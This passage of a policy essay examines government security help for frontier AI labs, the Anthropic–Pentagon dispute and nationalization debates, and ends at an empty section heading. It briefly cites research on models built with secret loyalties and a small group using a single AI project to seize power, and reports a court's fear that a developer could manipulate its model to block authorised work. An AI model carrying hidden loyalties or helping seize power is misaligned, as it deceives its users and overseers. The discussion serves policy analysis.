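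Nevo, who commented on a draft of the essay, also wants public money for secure chips and software. He goes further and asks for a government-owned data centre, quarterly mock attacks and compulsory repairs. Brundage's proposals would cost a government less, give it less power and be easier for companies to accept, but they would not make a careless company use the resulting tools.

His description of success may require more from the state than his list does. He wants teams with large resources to repeatedly try to break in, to check that the weights are safe, but he does not say who would run these tests. Gekker and colleagues write that companies can generally buy tests that imitate criminals and some state attackers, but that no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, so they are admitting a limit of their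 own product.

They suggest that a developer could partly get round the problem by giving private testers some of the advantages a state would otherwise have to gain for itself, such as an employee's access, entry to the building and full knowledge of the systems. The test would then start from a position that a successful spy might already have reached. But the developer would have to know which advantages a top intelligence service could realistically obtain, and much of that information is secret.

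## The view that partnership endangers developers' independence

A developer that depends on the state for cleared staff, guarded buildings and secret intelligence about attackers may find it hard to oppose the state on anything else. This is the main objection to the partnerships that Nevo, Harris and Harris, and others propose. Critics can accept that government help would make theft harder and still worry about what officials could demand afterwards and whether the company could refuse.

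### How help could become control

Suppose a developer freely accepts all the security help the government offers. It organises its research around who holds a clearance, moves its best weights into a government-owned data centre, and uses classified warnings to decide what to defend against. A few years later, leaving would mean replacing staff, moving the weights to a less secure building and losing the warnings, while the same foreign services kept trying to get in. If officials then wanted something unrelated to security, such as an end to the company's limits on military use, the company could not risk a dispute with them. They might never need to threaten it, because its managers would understand the risk without being told.

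How much power this gives officials depends on the kind of help:

| Help | What officials could do in a dispute | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about attackers | Stop sending them | Carry on with less notice of attacks |
| Mock attacks by the NSA | Stop them, or demand costlier repairs | Hire private testers, who lack the secret methods |
| Clearances for staff | Delay, refuse or withdraw them | Use private vetting, where the rules allow it |
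| A state-owned data centre | Decide who enters and what runs there | Move the model somewhere weaker, or stop using it |

Nevo's plan would create much more dependence than Covino and Delaney's, which consists mostly of information. A developer would be inconvenienced if it lost the warnings, but its work could stop if it lost the building.

A state-owned building also puts the weights within the government's reach. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can use them regardless of the seller's policy. The preprint makes sweeping claims on uneven evidence, and Grogan is writing about models anyone can download. But officials could do the same with a private model stored on their premises if they were willing to break the agreement or change the law.

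*Soft Nationalization*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out, has the fullest list of ways partnership could reduce developers' independence. It predicts that the US government will gradually gain power over the labs, without owning them, by choosing among thirteen sets of policy levers. Four of the sets concern security, and they include clearances for key researchers, limits on their travel, classification of their work, compulsory security practices, security audits by federal agencies, and a switch that would let an agency shut a model down.

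Nevo, Aschenbrenner and Arnold call for several of the same measures to protect labs. A clearance system keeps out spies, but it also lets officials decide who may work at a lab. In one of the essay's scenarios, set in 2029, news of Chinese progress on autonomous weapons leads Washington to adopt a single package that requires clearances, restricts sharing research abroad and puts government representatives on the labs' boards.

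The paper forecasts these measures and says it does not advocate any of them. It considers an outright takeover unlikely, because a takeover would damage an industry that Washington wants to keep ahead of China's and because softer measures would probably be enough. However, the dependence argument needs evidence that accepting one measure makes the next harder to resist, and the paper gives examples of separate measures instead. A commenter pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized. The authors replied that the label fits the whole range of measures better than it fits many of the individual ones, especially monitoring and oversight.

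### One project instead of several

The danger would be greater if the state merged the labs into one project, as Belfield's allied partnership eventually would. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons. While several labs compete, each has rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Competition also pushes them to sell their best models widely, so the rest of society gains abilities along with the developers. A single project would face neither pressure. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

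Forethought's researchers also worry about secret loyalties, where someone builds a model to serve a small group while it appears to serve everyone. Few people outside a single project would have the skill to detect this. The researchers think that, in the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent power.

A government could design the project with safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models or barring the project from political lobbying. But companies have to compete, whereas these safeguards would last only as long as officials were willing to keep them. The researchers conclude that the safeguards "would be easier to go back on", and ask what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

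On security, they think a single project would be harder to steal from but would also tempt attackers more, as Belfield's would. The attacks might also come sooner, leaving less time to build defences, and a large enough project might have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate labs combined. They think merging the labs would do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the means and the strongest motive. If so, a merger would help least against an OC5 operation, the threat that leads people to consider a merger.

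Close ties to the state might increase that threat even without a merger. In June 2026 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reported that Chinese analysts already saw Anthropic's engineers working inside the NSA as a sign that Washington was absorbing American AI labs. If Beijing regards a lab as part of the American military effort, it has more reason to make it one of its few highest-priority targets.

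Forethought's researchers' best guess is that merging the labs would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but they call this conclusion very uncertain. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the same danger, is deliberately one-sided but concedes that separate labs may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Both pieces discuss a project that doesn't exist, but events in 2026 provided some evidence about how the US government treats a developer that disagrees with it.

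### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic says it has supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, the contract ruled out using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

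The department wanted these limits removed. In September 2025 it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which describes a later court filing by Anthropic. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

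Besides threatening to end Anthropic's contract, officials said they might label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give the military wider use of its products without its consent, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the label would mean that Claude was too risky for the military to use, whereas the act would be needed only if the military couldn't do without it.

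Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and at 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced that he was applying the label. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated basic rights. At 9:56 p.m. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two limits, but it also allowed "any lawful purpose", and outsiders cannot check how the agreement reconciles that phrase with the limits.

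The department sent formal notices on 4 March, under two different laws. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), said that using one of them against an American company appeared to be unprecedented. The department had previously used it against foreign firms such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. Anthropic sued over each notice separately, and by November the two cases had gone in opposite directions:

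| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Reach | Pentagon contracts for military information systems | Could spread to civilian agencies after a review |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocked the label | 8 April: appeals court refused to pause it |
| Main ruling | August: judge found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech | 25 September: appeals court upheld the label, 2–1 |
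| Latest step | Ruling still in force in late September | 13 October: Anthropic asked for a rehearing; 18 November: government opposed it |

According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), the Justice Department said that Anthropic's limits could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. The department said it was acting because the company had refused contract terms, not because of the company's opinions about AI safety. The California judge, Rita Lin, did not believe this and found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

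The majority in Washington disagreed. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing authorised work. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

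This ruling matters for security help because, as Thiergart and colleagues noted, a developer might get some of that help by becoming a government supplier. On the majority's reading, officials could treat such a supplier as a security risk for openly limiting what its product will do. Anthropic similarly warned in its petition that US companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government told the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

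The full court may still overturn the decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

### Whether security help gave the Pentagon its power

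Nothing on the public record suggests that it did. Officials threatened to take away Anthropic's contracts and government customers, and to use the Defense Production Act. None of their known threats involved withdrawing warnings, clearances or protection. A developer that had never accepted any security help could have faced most of the same threats. President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results, whether or not they worked for the government.

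Anthropic could refuse partly because it depended little on the Pentagon's money. The Algorithmic Bridge puts Anthropic's annual revenue at the time at about $14 billion, so the contract was worth less than 1.5 per cent of a year's sales. The label was a greater danger than the lost contract, and executives said it could cost the company billions. But Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) that the label applied only when they used Claude directly in the department's contracts, and that the vast majority were therefore unaffected.

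The outcome might have been different if Anthropic's best weights had been in a building owned by Hegseth's department, where he could have locked out the company's own engineers. The case gives some support to people who fear dependence, since it shows that officials will punish a refusal with the means they have, and a guarded data centre would give them another. But it also supports the view that turning down security help protects a company's independence less than it seems to, because a government has other ways to put pressure on the company.

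The dispute also showed that the state depends on the labs. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), published by Nextgov, a news site on government technology, links to a June report that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during the dispute. The Cairo Review's essay lists military dependence among the things most likely to bring tighter state control. It predicts that if AI models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the government will demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. On this account, a lab may lose more independence by supplying the state with models than by accepting its protection.

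Parts of government can also work against each other. The NSA, the agency that Nevo and others most want to test the labs' defences, lost access to one of the most capable models because of a quarrel over Pentagon contracts. A developer that relied on the NSA's testers could lose them in a similar way, even against the NSA's wishes.

### The June directive

Security concerns played a larger part in Anthropic's next dispute, with the Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that any foreign person would need an export licence to use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), it even covered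 Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by shutting off both models for everyone.

The department acted after Amazon and other companies warned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding, and the government published no evidence. In late June, officials restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter to Anthropic on 30 June, and the company began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted US organisations.

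Officials do not appear to have used security help as a threat here either. They used export law, which applies to a company whether or not it has accepted anything from the state. They also feared that people would misuse the models through ordinary access, which is a different problem from the theft of weights. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, officials may have had secret evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but this is unlikely to have been their main reason for acting.

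But the episode does show officials using security as grounds for control. According to Engadget, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban after Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", so the company had to make promises about security before it could sell its product. For nearly three weeks, the order also let the government decide which of Anthropic's employees could use the company's best models, which is what critics fear from compulsory clearances.

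Commentators disagree about whether the directive had lasting effects. In July, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, described it as a brief experiment, after which Washington again let each company decide who could buy its models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI had both obtained government approval before releasing their latest models widely, and that other labs could expect the same. Both accounts can be true, because a company can choose its own customers and still need informal permission to launch. This need for permission, which is closer to government control, outlasted the directive.

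The Cairo Review's essay places both disputes in a sequence of stages. The government first learns what the labs are doing, through reports, tests and security requirements. It then attaches conditions to releases. Third, it integrates the labs into its own operations, with classified projects and secure facilities for selected models. In the essay's view, a formal takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed, or after a crisis. Clearances and guarded sites belong mostly to the third stage, so by this account the United States had started to control releases before it provided the kind of security help that people fear would lead to control.

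### Who wants the state to own the labs, and why

The Pentagon dispute also revived the debate over nationalization. Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data company that does a great deal of work for the US military. According to Futurism, he warned that the government will nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry destroys white-collar jobs and also snubs the armed forces. Palantir profits from the kind of cooperation he recommends, so his prediction is also a warning to competitors.

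Altman was more relaxed about the idea. He said he had long thought that AGI might be better as a government project, though this did not seem likely on the current path, and added that he didn't know. He was speaking in the days after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, when he had an interest in sounding comfortable with the state.

On 16 September 2026 an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies, as it had done with a 10 per cent share of the chipmaker Intel. He answered "I hope not" and said that the government should not "get in the middle", according to BOL News. He also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. In February he had publicly called Amodei a liar for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Michael evidently thinks a company can stay privately owned while the military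 decides how to use its product. A company worried about its independence therefore has little reason to be reassured if officials promise only not to buy it.

Some of the strongest support for nationalization comes from critics of both the companies and the security agencies. On 2 November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who writes about the war on terror and surveillance, called for the government to seize the AI companies without compensation. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and proposes taking it from them under the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic. Unlike those who worry that partnership will let officials control the labs, Ackerman fears that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state and worries about what their private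 owners will gain.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a more conditional proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If investors decide that the two companies cannot make money, the government should turn them into something like the national laboratories, with Congress overseeing the research and public utilities running the computers. Although Schneier is a well-known security expert, they do not list protection from foreign spies among the benefits. They want the most important models to be open and transparent, which would be hard to combine with the secrecy of SL5.

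The proposals by Ackerman and by Schneier and Sanders do not depend on the claim that only the state could keep a model from China. They are therefore little evidence of whether companies need help with security, but they show that the state could take over a lab for reasons that would remain even if the lab's security improved.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, explains why the nuclear comparison behind many of these proposals can mislead. She accepts one part of it, the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that power for this reason. Similarly, the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may later harm millions of people. But moving the labs into a Manhattan Project would not solve this concentration of power, because it would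 give the decisions to a very small group at the top of the government.

A full takeover would also be difficult. The Cairo Review's essay mentions disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the constitution. The blogger jhallard finds in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that in past cases the US government usually redirected factories and materials by making it profitable for private owners to do what it wanted. These cases suggest that Washington would be more likely to direct a lab's data centres than to own the lab. A developer that had moved into a government building would still have reason to worry about such direction.

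### Limiting what help costs

One reply to the dependence argument is that the law can allow government help without government control. A contract could let the government guard a site but bar it from using the model inside, and a statute could forbid agencies to withdraw protection over an unrelated disagreement. Protection could be assigned to an agency that doesn't buy AI models, so that officials who want concessions on military use don't also control the guards.

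Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence for this. Its contract contained the two limits, but that did not stop the Pentagon from demanding new terms and then punishing the company for refusing them. Statutes and the Constitution protected it better. Anthropic cited the limits of the procurement law to reassure customers in its February statement, and it won its case in California on First Amendment grounds. But the Washington majority accepted that the department had skipped some procedural steps and, according to Anthropic's petition, called this harmless because following them would not have changed the decision. Written safeguards protect developers much less if courts excuse the government for ignoring them.

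The courts were also slow. The first order in Anthropic's favour came 22 days after the formal notices, and the Washington case was still open more than eight months after them. A software company can keep selling to other customers for that long, but a developer locked out of its only secure data centre would have to stop its most important work or move its weights somewhere less safe. It would need a contract, agreed before any dispute, that guaranteed it time to leave and a safe place to go.

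Another reply is that a developer could lose its independence sooner by refusing help. If China stole a leading model from a company that had turned the NSA away, officials would have a strong argument for never trusting private firms with such models again. The Cairo Review article predicts stricter control if a rival state is found to be using frontier models in its armed forces in a way that threatens America's advantage, and a stolen model could lead to that. The June directive makes this more plausible, since the Commerce Department acted after one reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

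No one can say how likely such a reaction is. Past leaks of leading models did not lead to a takeover, but those models could do far less than today's. The argument is also a stronger case for good security than for state help. Where a company can protect itself, it can reduce the risk of theft without becoming dependent, as Brundage wants. It has to choose between security and independence only for the measures it cannot carry out alone.

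Defence contractors are the most common example of combining private ownership with state secrets. Their employees hold clearances and their sites follow government rules, but they still belong to shareholders. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that AI labs will end up in a similar position, with mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. The contractors are good evidence that clearances do not lead to nationalization, but weaker evidence that clearances leave a company free to refuse the state. A defence contractor normally builds what the military orders and doesn't decide how the military uses it, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep that decision for two kinds of use.

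AI developers have an advantage over most contractors because they earn most of their money elsewhere. Top-level security could weaken this advantage, because a developer could not sell online access to a model inside the isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose. If the most capable models were all kept in such networks and the government became their main customer, Anthropic's 1.5 per cent could become a much larger share. A developer could limit this dependence by keeping weaker models on public sale and protecting only its few most dangerous ones at SL5.

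To avoid the worst outcome, Forethought's researchers suggest that the government provide or require strong security at several labs instead of merging them. Each lab would then have competitors, so the state could lose one partner without losing all access to AI, and officials would have less reason to force a company to comply. However, competition does not protect the limits a company tries to impose. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon less than five hours after Hegseth said he was blacklisting Anthropic.

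## What only a government can supply

People who want the government to help protect AI developers usually mention six things: secret intelligence about attackers, staff vetting, buildings cleared for classified work, mock attacks by agency experts, armed protection, and the pursuit of spies. Companies cannot buy some of these at any price, because US law reserves the task to officials or the necessary knowledge is secret. Companies could provide the rest themselves but do not want to pay for them, so a subsidy or a rule would be enough.

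| Help | Who may provide it in the United States | What a company can buy or copy | What it might stop that private security would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence | The agencies that hold it | Commercial reports on hacking groups | A planned operation that has left no trace inside the company |
| Vetting with government files | Federal investigators | Background checks and monitoring, within employment law | An applicant whose foreign ties only an agency knows about |
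| Cleared sites and secure rooms | A federal security agency, once a sponsor asks | The building, though not the secret parts of the standards | Eavesdropping by methods whose countermeasures are secret |
| Mock attacks with agency methods | The NSA, Cyber Command or the CIA | Commercial testers | A break-in through a weakness that only a top agency can find |
| Armed protection | Private guards; police and the armed forces against a raid | Guards, fences and barriers | An armed raid or a drone attack |
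| Prosecution and counter-intelligence | The Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies | Lawsuits and internal investigations | Recruiters whom agents catch before they reach the staff |

### Secret intelligence

Security firms sell reports on foreign hacking groups, based largely on what they see in their customers' networks. An intelligence agency may also be reading the attackers' messages. This matters most when a foreign service has recruited an employee. A researcher who copies files he is allowed to open may look no different from his colleagues, so the company's monitoring might never flag him, but an agency that intercepts his handlers' messages could identify him.

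Agencies can remove the secret details from a warning and publish the rest, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI did with their distillation advisory. Every developer can act on a public warning, but attackers can also read it. Fuller warnings go only to people with clearances, which the Department of Homeland Security can sponsor for selected people at companies that run critical infrastructure, even without a classified contract. The US government already counts information technology as critical infrastructure, so some developers may be eligible without the special AI designation that Covino and Delaney want.

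No company can buy the intelligence that government agencies collect on state attackers. But an agency can warn a developer only about operations it has detected, and even then it may withhold the warning to protect its source. A developer therefore cannot rely on being warned when it plans its defences.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company, and not just one of its employees, may have access to classified information. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, quotes the federal rule that a contractor "cannot apply for its own" clearance. The process runs as follows:

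1. An agency awards or prepares a contract that involves classified information. According to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer, a form attached to the contract specifies the level of clearance the work requires.
2. The agency sponsors the company. A contractor that already has a clearance can do this too, if it wants the company as a subcontractor.
3. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that the company has a "bona fide need" to see classified information for that contract.
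4. The company files its forms within 20 days, and its key managers apply for personal clearances by day 45.
5. Officials check whether foreigners own or control the company, and then decide.

Jones reports that DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 per cent of them as incomplete. The agency publishes no estimate of how long a clearance takes.

Cleared staff may see only the classified material they need for their contract, up to the level of their clearance. A company can hold a clearance without being allowed to store classified material on its own premises, in which case its staff read the material at the sponsor's site. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for universities with slides from a DCSA official, suggests that a university could set up a separate legal entity to hold the clearance. A developer might do something similar,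 so that a small cleared unit received warnings while most researchers worked as before. The unit could tell engineers to change a setting, but often could not tell them why.

A developer that wants help only to protect its own models needs classified information to do so, but it normally gets a clearance only by doing classified work for somebody else. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, an article for employers, explains that a business cannot buy a clearance for an employee "on speculation". The largest developers have met this requirement by selling to the government. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions that the company already had researchers with clearances, and Anthropic has supplied models for use on classified networks. An agency could award other developers a small classified contract for the security work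 itself, which is roughly what Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

Clearing a company to handle classified information does not make its model weights classified. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, which normally excludes weights that a company trains for its own purposes. Arnold's plan to treat the most dangerous models as state secrets would therefore probably need new legislation.

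A company can replicate a government's secure rooms more easily than its security clearances. It can build to the published rules and pay specialists to search for hidden microphones. But Harris and Harris noted that the standards for blocking the signals computers give off are classified. Official accreditation is useful mainly because it comes with inspectors who know those standards.

### Vetting staff

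Employment law bars private companies from using some of the government's methods. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not ask staff to take a lie-detector test, except in narrow cases such as investigating a particular theft. The same law lets the government test people who work for certain defence and intelligence contractors. Employers also generally may not reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or a government contract requires citizenship.

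A developer that took on classified work could escape the restrictions on polygraph tests and citizenship requirements, but it might gain little. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff in federal agencies. Requiring citizenship would exclude many of the people who build the models.

The more important difference is the information each side can search. A private investigator can check court records, degrees, former employers and, with permission, credit history, but he cannot ask the CIA whether an applicant's old supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. A check against secret files might catch a planted agent whose public record is clean. It would help much less with an honest employee whom a foreign service starts to threaten years later, and his manager may notice that something is wrong before any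 official does.

The government could give developers the useful part of its vetting without a full clearance system. The FBI already screens people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, including those in private laboratories, which do not need a classified contract. The law lets officials exclude anyone they reasonably suspect of being an agent of a foreign power. A similar check for the few people who can reach a leading model's weights would probably take an act of Congress, but it would give officials no say over research. Officials could still abuse the power to exclude people, so rejected staff would need a way to appeal.

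### Mock attacks and what the NSA offers

Commercial testers cannot fully imitate an OC5 operation, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge, and what the NSA openly offers private firms would not fill the gap. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses, scans internet-facing systems, and shares threat information, all free to companies that work for the Defense Department. The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, publishes advice on protecting AI systems. These services could help against criminals and some routine state operations, but they fall far short of the quarterly mock attacks that Nevo proposes. The free services also depend on defence work, so a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, could lose them.

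In 2026 the NSA took on another kind of testing. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". These tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, not how hard the model is to steal.

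The order also requires suitable protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders, when developers show models to the government before release. This is sensible because every additional person with access is another target for spies. But these protections only address leaks by the government and do not secure the copies that the developer keeps.

### Guards, drones and raids

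A developer can hire armed guards, build fences and put barriers in front of its gates. That would stop most intruders, and probably the cheap physical attack that Harris and Harris's special forces operators identified. Private owners of nuclear power plants protect them this way, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests their guards with mock raids. But the commission does not require owners to defend their plants against an attack by an enemy state. It leaves that defense to the government.

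Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shot one down over its own data centre could be committing a crime. Jamming the drone's radio signal is also illegal, so the company could buy the equipment but could not legally use it.

The special forces raid Aschenbrenner describes is the attack for which a developer most clearly needs the state. It is also one of the least likely ways to steal a model quietly, because the attacker could hardly deny an attack on American soil. The threat of military retaliation already protects every developer to some extent, including those that have not accepted government help.

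### Catching and punishing spies

Only the government can send a thief to prison. It needs no special relationship with the developer to do so, because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 already allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. The law applies only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so a developer's careless security might weaken the case against the thief.

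Prosecution usually comes after the damage is done. In 2024, prosecutors charged the former Google engineer whom Harris and Harris cite, alleging that he had copied files about the company's AI systems in 2022 and 2023. The fear of prison may deter some employees, but it does little to deter an intelligence officer who never leaves his own country. Trump's June order prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so it would not cover a spy who stole weights by older methods, though the theft would still be a crime.

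Government counter-intelligence can act earlier than a company can. The FBI can tap a suspected spy recruiter's phone with a court's permission, and the State Department can refuse him a visa. A company can only investigate its own staff, dismiss them or sue. If it found its stolen weights on a foreign server, it could not lawfully break in to delete them. Cyber Command might, but it would have to act before the thief made another copy.

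Developers cannot replace these government powers, which might stop a foreign spy from recruiting an employee when private security would discover it too late or never. The powers also create little of the dependence that critics of partnership fear, because the FBI can pursue a spy at a company that has no clearances, government contracts or official testers.

### What Washington had set up by November 2026

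The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence officials work with leading developers to protect their AI from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and new technical standards for high-security data centres that would serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies, not the developers' own research.

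Trump's order of June 2026 declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" but sets up no programme to guard model weights. Most of it is about protecting other people from what AI can do. The Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and agencies are to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. The order mostly treats AI developers as suppliers of those tools. Developers might still benefit from the repairs, since they use much of the same software as everyone else.

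The order also asked agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House met the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, citing US media, says officials then met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finalise the process. The process was to cover only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish.

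Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, said the work concerned "secret safety measures" and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as improvised. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was more forgiving, arguing that the government was mainly getting a head start on what new models could do in cyber operations, which it would naturally want to keep private.

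Press accounts of the framework concern the danger that models pose to others, not the risk of theft. The confidential part might include help with developers' own security, which would be reasonable to keep secret because the details would help attackers. But without evidence of such help, outsiders cannot count the framework as protection for model weights.

A developer would also want to know who sees the results when officials examine its models. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that had shown government testers its weaknesses would have reason to worry if the findings reached officials it was in a dispute with.

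The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is no more specific about theft. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might treat control over the weights as an internal control, but nothing in that description requires it, and the accord is voluntary.

The day after the signing, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, questioned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead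 in AI with a single click. The companies did not immediately comment.

Much of the relevant information starts with the companies, as Khanna's letters illustrate. An agency may know what a foreign intelligence service intends, but the developer is more likely to see the failed logins, the odd requests for access and the employee who copies too much. Yet developers have commercial reasons not to report an embarrassing breach, and Alper notes that few thefts of model weights are publicly known. Congress could require confidential reports from developers without providing any security services in return.

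*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced a joint report by that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. The longest of the report's five groups of recommendations is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". But the main findings concern American companies' use of cheap Chinese models and Chinese developers' distillation of American ones, and none is about stolen weights. The report also has a classified annex, which a developer's security staff could not read without clearances that are hard to get.

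Four bills that House Republicans introduced that month would change little for developers' own defences. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that one would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the IT sector. Another would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements, but the board could not enforce them. It could be useful after a theft of weights, because other developers would learn how the theft happened.

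### Britain's arrangements

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British rules matter too. British companies also need a sponsor and a genuine government need to get security clearances for themselves or their staff. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises companies on digital security, while the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises them on buildings and staff. The AI Security Institute mainly tests what models can do. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for a foreign power.

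The most useful British precedent is CBEST, a Bank of England scheme in which approved private firms attack a bank's live systems by imitating the groups most likely to target it. Regulators then follow up on the weaknesses found. Government agencies could similarly tell vetted private testers which methods to imitate when testing AI developers. These tests would be better than ordinary commercial ones, though they wouldn't match a real OC5 operation. Developers also wouldn't have to let government hackers into their systems.

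### The model that went to Los Alamos

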